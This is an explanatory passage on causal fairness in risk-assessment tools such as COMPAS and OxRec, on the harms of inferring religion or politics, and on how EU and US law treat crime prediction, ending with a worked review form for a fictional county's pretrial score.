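Counterfactual fairness forbids every influence of group on the prediction, however indirect. Path-specific fairness forbids only the influences that someone has marked as unfair. Researchers commonly divide the link between group and score into three parts:

- Direct influence: an assessor gives a higher score to a Muslim than to a Christian with the same file.
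- Indirect influence through mediators: group affects where someone lives, and living there leads to more arrests.
- Spurious association through confounders: growing up in a particular city may affect both which church someone attends and how often the police stop them. Changing churches wouldn't change their arrest record.

Suppose a tool's score is a person's number of priors, plus 2 if they are jobless and 1 if they belong to the heavily policed group. The man with 5 priors is jobless and belongs to that group, so he scores 8. In the other group, he would have had 4 priors and a job, so he would have scored 4.

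| Influence of group removed | His score |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Direct | 7 |
| Through policing and priors | 7 |
| Through employment | 6 |
| All three | 4 |

Group membership accounts for 4 of his 8 points. Reviewers who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about how unfair the tool is. One who considers joblessness a legitimate sign of risk, whatever its cause, would call 2 of those 4 points unfair. Another might call all 4 unfair, because a court shouldn't hold employers' prejudice against him.

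Such judgements can differ widely, as a well-known case from the University of California, Berkeley, shows. In the 1970s its graduate school accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but within departments women did about as well as men. Women were more likely than men to apply to departments with many applicants for each place. Kusner and colleagues judge this influence of sex on admission acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, disagree because they think the association of mathematics with men is exactly what makes people worry about discrimination.

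Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give an example with a finer distinction. Race may affect an applicant's educational opportunities, which affect both how well prepared they are and how they do in an admissions test. A committee might accept the influence through preparation but object to the part that reflects access to test coaching. Formally, if D is the decision and Π the set of paths marked as unfair, the rule is

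E[D with group changed along Π | W] = E[D | W]

where E is the average and W contains the facts on which the rule compares people. If Π includes every path and W every feature, this is counterfactual fairness again.

The law doesn't obviously settle which paths to mark. *FairPFN* (2025) presents direct and indirect effects as corresponding to the American doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the direct effect doesn't capture everything American employment law forbids, since the law also covers decisions in which sex or religion was one of several motives.

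### A causal audit of COMPAS

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimated these parts for COMPAS. They used ProPublica's data on race, sex, age, number of priors and seriousness of the charge, and counted a score above 5 as high. They used an algorithm to search for diagrams compatible with the data, then chose one using background knowledge. In that diagram, no path leads from race to the score, and the two correlate only through unobserved common causes. The researchers suggest postcode as an example of such a cause.

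| Part of the link between race and a high score | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0 |
| Indirect | 0 |
| Spurious | 23.5 to 27.7 percentage points |

By this analysis, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, although about 49% of black defendants and 23.5% of others had high scores. Rho and colleagues still consider the spurious part of this difference unfair, because an algorithm that can infer someone's postcode may use it to the disadvantage of black defendants.

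The zeros follow from the diagram. Rho and colleagues define the spurious part as

P(high score if not black | black) − P(high score if not black | not black)

If race has no effect on the score, "high score if not black" is the same as "high score", and the formula reduces to the raw gap of 25.4 points. The analysis therefore relabels the gap without explaining it. The paper also describes the figure as how much a non-black defendant's chance of a high score would rise if they had been black. That can't be right, because in the diagram changing a defendant's race doesn't affect their score.

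The result depends heavily on the assumed direction of causation between race and postcode. In their policing example, Kusner and colleagues assume that race affects where people live. Postcode is then a mediator, and a gap in predictions that arises through it violates counterfactual fairness. This direction seems more plausible for a defendant's current address, which can't have caused their race, though the history of segregation may have influenced both.

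Other recent studies of these data do include effects of race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that three causal methods found racial bias in COMPAS. Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, study rearrest instead of the score, and assume that race affects rearrest both directly and through priors and the current charge. On that assumption, race accounts for 5.0% of the variation in rearrest and age for 12.8%. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) also has arrows from race to priors and the charge, but declines to interpret the result as a causal effect of race.

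### Can anyone change only a person's race or religion?

Some critics, including Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, doubt that the question behind counterfactual fairness makes sense. Their first example is a causal diagram with arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting the pope's infallibility. Causal diagrams assume modularity, which means that someone could change one of these links without changing the rest. Under that assumption, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects.

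Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that such beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it. They compare separating the two to taking a hydrogen atom from a water molecule and asking how the water behaves, when what remains isn't water. They make the same argument about sex and race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) also urges caution about counterfactuals that involve social categories. The objection is persuasive for the predictions of religion discussed earlier, because it is hard to say what a devout Muslim student in the Netherlands would be like if they weren't Muslim but were otherwise the same, or whether they would still fast.

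Kusner and colleagues think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They use "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. One is changing how others perceive a person. For example, researchers can put a different name on a job application and see whether the employer responds differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think people usually misinterpret these experiments too, because a name matters only through what the group means in society. Still, such an experiment can show whether an assessor treats two otherwise identical files differently, which a defendant would want to know.

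It can't show why the man in the example has 5 priors. To investigate that, a reviewer can ask how many arrests he would have had if the police had patrolled his district no more than other districts. This question doesn't require imagining him with another race or religion, and evidence about patrols can help answer it.

### Can data confirm the diagram?

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different diagrams. Data can rule out many of them but not all, because different diagrams can fit the same figures, as in the earlier example of jobs and addiction.

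*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a model against many diagrams. The researchers resample the data repeatedly, collect the diagrams that an algorithm finds each time, and report how much the fairness results vary. On invented data, the results depended on the background assumptions. Fewer predictions changed with group when the researchers ruled out an arrow from group to one of the two features. With COMPAS, they report well-known biases with high confidence even under minimal assumptions. This is more informative than an audit with a single diagram. But the algorithm has its own assumptions, including that the data contain every common cause and that nothing distorted who was included, and arrest records are unlikely to meet either condition.

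Even the right diagram may not determine how many priors someone would have had in the other group. Suppose U in the priors example is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. People outside the heavily policed group then have 0 to 4 priors, and people in it have 1 to 5. If the formula for the heavily policed group were 3 − U instead of 3 + U, the diagram and the spread of priors in each group would be the same, but the man with 5 priors would have a U of −2 instead of 2. In the other group, he would then have had no priors instead of 4.

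The alternative formula is far-fetched, because it implies that the people with the most arrests under heavy policing would have the fewest under light policing. But no data could rule it out, even if an experiment could assign people to groups at random. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations generally can't be tested, and they treat them as provisional conjectures. When there are competing models, they suggest requiring approximate fairness under all of them. Rho and colleagues' method can report a range for a fairness measure when the data allow several values. Either approach is better than giving a single precise answer, though a range covers only the possibilities someone thought to include.

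### The cost of a causal constraint

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a practical objection. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is one that every decision-maker in a broad class would want to replace. For a college with a limited number of places, the conditions are roughly these:

1. The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each group, but may differ in how much they value diversity.
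2. Each group includes some applicants worth admitting.
3. The value of applicants varies smoothly, both as they are and as they would be in another group, so that no large block of people has exactly the same value.
4. W takes a finite number of values, at least two of which occur in every group.

Then for almost every distribution of applicants, there is another policy that admits no more people and that all of these decision-makers would prefer. Any exceptions are as rare as a dart landing exactly on a chosen point. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove similar results for two other causal definitions of fairness. The theorem doesn't state that every group ends up worse off, but in their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the alternative policies led to both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

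In that example, both counterfactual and path-specific fairness had the even more drastic effect of forcing the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test score. Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have a 30% chance. Fairness requires this to equal the average chance of all the applicants they might have been in the other group. If they could have had any test score there, the average can be 30% only if everyone in that group has a 30% chance, since nobody has more. Everyone in the first group must then have a 30% chance too, because their chance has to equal the other group's average.

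This stronger result assumes that there are finitely many feature combinations, that all of them occur, and that changing any applicant's group could give them any test score. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and group didn't affect age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

The priors example doesn't require a lottery because heavier policing adds exactly one arrest to the record of everyone in the heavily policed group. A court could make its rule counterfactually fair by flagging people in that group at 5 priors and everyone else at 4. But if heavy policing had given some people three extra arrests and others none, and the court couldn't tell which people were which, it might have to ignore priors altogether. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect effects that are the same for everyone to be the exception, which seems right.

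A defender of causal fairness can answer that fairness is meant to limit how decision-makers pursue their aims. A court that refuses to hold a defendant's religion against him may lose some accuracy, and few people would call that a mistake. This reply works well where the influence is clearly wrong, such as an assessor's prejudice. It is weaker in the college example, where the constraint also defeats the aim of admitting more disadvantaged students. The theorem is not a reason to prefer equal error rates either, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for those.

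### When the analysis is worth its assumptions

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models by arguing that they make explicit the assumptions behind people's intuitions about fairness. This is useful even when people dispute those assumptions. For example, two reviewers who disagree about COMPAS can at least find out whether they disagree about how race affects where people live or about whether a court should consider that effect.

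A numerical estimate is more credible when the reviewer can name a specific causal path and has evidence about it from outside the model's data. If victim surveys show how many offences lead to an arrest in each district, the reviewer can estimate how far policing inflates some people's records. To test for prejudice among the officials who fill in a questionnaire, the reviewer can give them files that are identical except for the names. The estimate is also more credible if it holds under every causal diagram that informed people consider plausible.

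When the answer depends on a single disputed arrow, as it does for race and COMPAS, the reviewer should publish the results with and without it. Given the lottery result, it seems safer to use a causal test to find problems than to impose it as a strict rule on every decision. For OxRec, an investigator could start by comparing reported crimes with arrests in each postcode, to investigate how much of the link between neighbourhood and recorded reoffending comes from differences in policing.

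## Deciding whether the model should be used

Even if the Dutch probation service repaired OxRec, and a new audit found it accurate, calibrated for every group and free of influences that reviewers consider unfair, somebody would still have to decide whether judges should see the scores. These checks don't show whether a court may count a man's neighbourhood against him, what he can do if his file contains a mistake, or whether a gentler measure would work as well. For models of politics and religion, passing them can make the harm worse.

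### The harm in guessing beliefs

Suppose someone wants a list of the 2,000 members of a minority religion in a town of 100,000. A wrong guess attributes to someone a belief they don't hold, and even a right one may expose a belief they wanted to keep private.

| Model | Members listed | Others listed by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of members, flags 3% of others | 1,800 | 2,940 |
| Finds 99% of members, flags 0.1% of others | 1,980 | 98 |

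The more accurate model removes nearly all the mistaken names from the list, but it adds 180 believers. This makes it more dangerous to members of the religion if the list's owner wants to harass them. People listed by mistake may suffer the same harassment, and they can't easily prove that they aren't believers. A more accurate model of reoffending, by contrast, could at least keep some harmless people out of jail.

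The harm a prediction does depends on who receives it and what they do with it. The Dutch study of fasting needed predictions about individual students only to estimate an average effect on grades. A political party that sends someone the wrong leaflet wastes the postage. A police force that watches people because of their predicted religion does much more damage, and people who expect to be watched may stop attending services or speaking openly.

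Anyone who wants to make such guesses can buy data that reveal far more than age and income. Bowman and Dwyer (2026), in a document on the website of California's privacy regulator, describe three main sources of the personal information that data brokers collect and resell. Mobile apps, such as weather apps and games, contain code that collects data. Automated auctions for advertising space broadcast a phone's location and identity thousands of times a day. Brokers also combine public records, social media posts and purchase histories. Location records that place a phone at the same church every Sunday morning are better evidence of its owner's religion than a postcode, because they are specific to that person.

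Governments buy these data too. According to AdExchanger's *The New Data Buyer In Town; The Old Agency Buyer Of AI* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel acknowledged at a Senate hearing in March 2026 that the bureau buys location data tied to American citizens, and said this complied with the Constitution. Critics call the practice the data broker loophole because it lets agencies buy personal data without a warrant. AI makes it cheaper to search the data for particular kinds of people. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, the US privacy group EPIC cites a New York Times report that talks between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of Defense collapsed over safeguards against mass surveillance. The government reportedly wanted to use Anthropic's AI on bulk commercial data about Americans, including their locations and web browsing. Brown was still urging Congress to close such loopholes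 in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat* (October 2026).

Private buyers can be dangerous as well. In June 2025, a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of Minnesota's House of Representatives, and her husband. Biometric Update's *There's a national reckoning in the US on data brokers* reports that, according to investigators, the alleged killer had used data brokers and people-search websites to compile dossiers. Hortman's politics were public, so he didn't need a model to guess them. A list of inferred beliefs would let someone pick out private citizens in the same way.

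### Against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues make the best-known general case against using models like COMPAS. They argue against predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. A college does this if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not if it trains a model to imitate its admissions officers, because that model doesn't predict a future event. Guessing someone's present religion also falls outside the definition, so the argument mainly concerns reoffending.

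They list seven flaws that they think better engineering can't easily fix:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. | A student may be likely to leave school because of a planned move, which extra support won't prevent. |
| The label differs from the real aim. | An employer who predicts sales ignores how staff treat customers and colleagues. |
| The training data don't match the place of use. | In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people. |
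| Social outcomes are hard to predict. | People commit some crimes on the spur of the moment. |
| Errors differ between groups. | Oregon withdrew a tool for choosing which families to investigate after critics found racial bias in a similar one. |
| People can't contest the result. | A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and they had no recourse. |
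| People adapt to the score. | A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, giving them a reason to neglect their health. |

By this stage, a reviewer has already checked for the first five flaws. The last two are additional reasons for caution. Some versions of COMPAS ask defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and the safer answer is easy to guess. A defendant who wants to challenge a score needs to know what data and formula produced it, and needs someone with the authority to correct mistakes. Providing both takes staff time, which reduces the savings that sellers promise.

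To test the list, Wang and colleagues looked for each flaw in eight tools, including COMPAS, and found some evidence for all 56 pairings of flaw and tool. But in 34 of these, the evidence was only partial or circumstantial, sometimes because it came from a similar tool. They attribute this partly to developers' secrecy. They chose widely used tools with serious consequences, so the eight aren't a random sample.

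They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default. Until now, civil society groups have had to show that a tool does harm. The proposal would instead require developers and the institutions that use the tool to show that it doesn't, by answering 27 questions about the seven flaws. They don't propose a ban, and they have little objection to a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday, because a wrong guess does almost no harm. They demand more when a public body uses the tool, when the consequences are severe, when the tool imposes burdens rather than offers opportunities, and when people can't go elsewhere. Pretrial detention meets all four conditions, including the last, because a defendant can't choose another court.

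### Compared with what?

One objection to rejecting a tool is that judges must then rely on their own judgement. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that people can make decisions without saying what they are trying to achieve. They also concede that writing a decision down as a formula can make discrimination easier to see. ProPublica could count COMPAS's false positives because the tool had recorded a score for every defendant, which judges don't do.

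Risk tools probably rank people better than unaided readers do, but the PSA didn't measurably improve outcomes in Dane County, so the evidence doesn't settle whether to use them. It therefore seems right to put the burden of proof on the developer, as long as the tool is compared with current practice and not with perfection. A court that requires a tool to be flawless but doesn't require judges to justify their hunches may keep the worse of the two.

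There are alternatives to the model besides human judgement. Wang and colleagues suggest simple formulas that anyone can check, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, though they doubt that lotteries suit bail. Another option is to set priorities by broad category. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States gave them first to groups such as health workers and older people. Age served as a rough prediction of risk, but the public could understand the categories, argue about them and plan ahead, which would have been difficult with a secret score for each person.

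An institution can also change the intervention instead of changing who receives it. Wang and colleagues say they have found no problem in which prediction alone was enough to identify the best intervention. Choosing whom to detain comes close to an exception, since jail prevents nearly everyone from missing court. But a county that considers only whom to detain may never learn that a text message would have brought many of the same people to court.

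### What European law forbids

Two bans in the EU's AI Act, which have applied since February 2, 2025, come close to Sublime's targets. Article 5(1)(d) forbids using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. For example, according to the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, if police predict crime solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, the practice "may be assumed to be prohibited".

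The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The word "solely" also narrows the ban considerably. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the ban doesn't cover all crime prediction. Tools outside it count as high-risk, so they are legal but must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools for predicting reoffending, so legislators evidently expected some to remain in use. A tool like RisCanvi, which staff use in their own evaluations of people already convicted, is probably among them. A score based only on income and postcode would be much harder to defend.

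Article 5(1)(g) forbids using biometric data, such as faces, to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data sets, and some sorting of biometric data in law enforcement. The ban covers much of what Sublime calls physiognomy, so guessing a person's religion from a photograph can be illegal. It does not cover social astrology, such as guessing religion from a name, neighbourhood and income, which data-protection law governs instead.

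The EU left both bans unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5, both on sexual images, and postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as crime prediction from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then have a grace period as long as their design doesn't change significantly. Another change helps auditors, who need to know people's religion to compare errors between religions. A new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards.

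Breaking an Article 5 ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, no authority had announced any enforcement of these bans as of early 2026.

### Inferred beliefs under the GDPR

The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in force. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them, such as a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it added that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so a company can't defend its guesses about religion by pointing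 out that many of them are wrong.

From 2017, the Austrian postal company used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic facts, and sold addresses for targeted advertising. One man, who had never consented, learned that the company had linked him to a party whose views offended him. Austrian courts ordered it to stop processing these data about him. He also sought €1,000 in compensation for the upset. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can claim compensation for even minor damage caused by a breach of the GDPR, but not for the breach alone.

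For most criminal justice work, police, prosecutors and authorities carrying out criminal sentences come under the Law Enforcement Directive instead of the GDPR. The directive allows them to use sensitive data only where strictly necessary and forbids profiling that discriminates on the basis of such data. A reviewer would start with the directive for OxRec and with the GDPR for a party's voter database.

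### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court also accepted the use of sex in COMPAS. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. The judge referred to his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, because he couldn't examine the secret formula and because he was being judged by the behaviour of a group.

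The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges can't use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also warn judges that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about the scores of minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

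The warnings are accurate but of little use to a judge. A judge who reads that scores may be too high for some defendants still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

### Scoring attitudes and relatives

*Loomis* didn't settle whether a court may count a person's beliefs or family against them. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, examined the questionnaires and scoring sheets of COMPAS and three other instruments used at sentencing in at least one US state. One of them, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, scores people on whether they have an "unfavorable attitude toward convention", some criminal acquaintances, or a criminal family member or spouse.

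Karp argues that such items correlate only weakly with reoffending, that nobody has shown them to cause it, and that including them has made some instruments less accurate. This can be true even though the Level of Service Inventory ranked people on probation better than online participants did, because a form can work well thanks to its questions about criminal history even if its questions about attitudes contribute nothing.

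The constitutional argument differs for beliefs, relatives and friends. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment, which protects speech and association, barred prosecutors from telling a sentencing jury that a murderer belonged to a white racist prison gang, because his membership had no connection to the issues in the case. Karp reasons that abstract beliefs on a general risk form have no such connection either, and that calling them "just one factor" doesn't solve the problem. She thinks that scoring relatives' crimes at any stage of a case violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because it punishes people for their kin. She considers the constitutional protection for friendships weaker, and objects to items about friends mainly because they are hard to measure and predict little.

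No court has to accept this reasoning, and a state could reply that a risk score isn't a punishment. That reply is weak when a higher score can mean a longer sentence. Karp also presumes that judges usually see only the total, the scores for each category and a few notes, which would make it hard for them to disregard an improper item. Her advice is to stop scoring attitudes and associations until someone can do it soundly and constitutionally, and the scores are more useful than a written description.

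### A completed review form

Marlow, a fictional American county, wants its judges to see a risk score before they decide whom to detain until trial. A company calculates the score from age, previous arrests, employment, postcode and whether a parent has been to prison. The county tested the score on 2,000 released defendants, of whom 500 were arrested again before trial.

| Question | Answer for Marlow County |
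|---|---|
| 1. What do the makers claim? | They claim to predict a new arrest before trial. Their brochure also calls unemployment a "driver" of crime, without evidence. |
| 2. What does the label record, and for whom? | It records any new arrest, however minor, and only for released people. Police make twice as many arrests per reported crime in the city centre as elsewhere. |
| 3. How accurate is it on new people? | The AUC is 0.68, compared with 0.67 for age and previous arrests alone. Of 500 people flagged, 200 had a new arrest, a precision of 40%. |
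| 4. What produces the correlations? | Nobody knows. Postcode may partly measure policing, and the police have changed their patrols since the county collected the data. |
| 5. What would acting on the score change? | Detention would prevent some arrests but might cost people their jobs. The county has not run a trial. |
| 6. How do errors differ between groups? | The false positive rate is 28% for the county's main minority and 15% for everyone else. Precision is 40% for both. |
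| 7. Does group membership have an unfair influence? | Probably, through postcode. Without postcode and the question about parents, the gap in false positive rates falls from 13 points to 8 and the AUC stays at 0.68. |
| 8. Does it guess or score beliefs or associations? | It doesn't score beliefs, but it counts a parent's imprisonment against the defendant. |
| 9. Can defendants see, correct and challenge it? | They can see the score but not the data or the weights. |
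| 10. Is this use lawful? | That is uncertain. State courts haven't ruled on secret formulas, and the question about parents invites an equal-protection challenge. |
| 11. What is the best alternative? | A public formula using age and previous arrests, together with text-message reminders of court dates. |
| **Decision** | **Don't use the score to detain people. Test the public formula in a randomised trial, as a way to release low-risk defendants sooner.** |

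The answers to questions 3, 7 and 11 are enough to reject the company's score, because a free public formula ranks people almost as well without using their postcode or information about their parents. The public formula may also be biased, since it uses previous arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. The county should assess it with the same form, and answer question 5 again when the trial results arrive.
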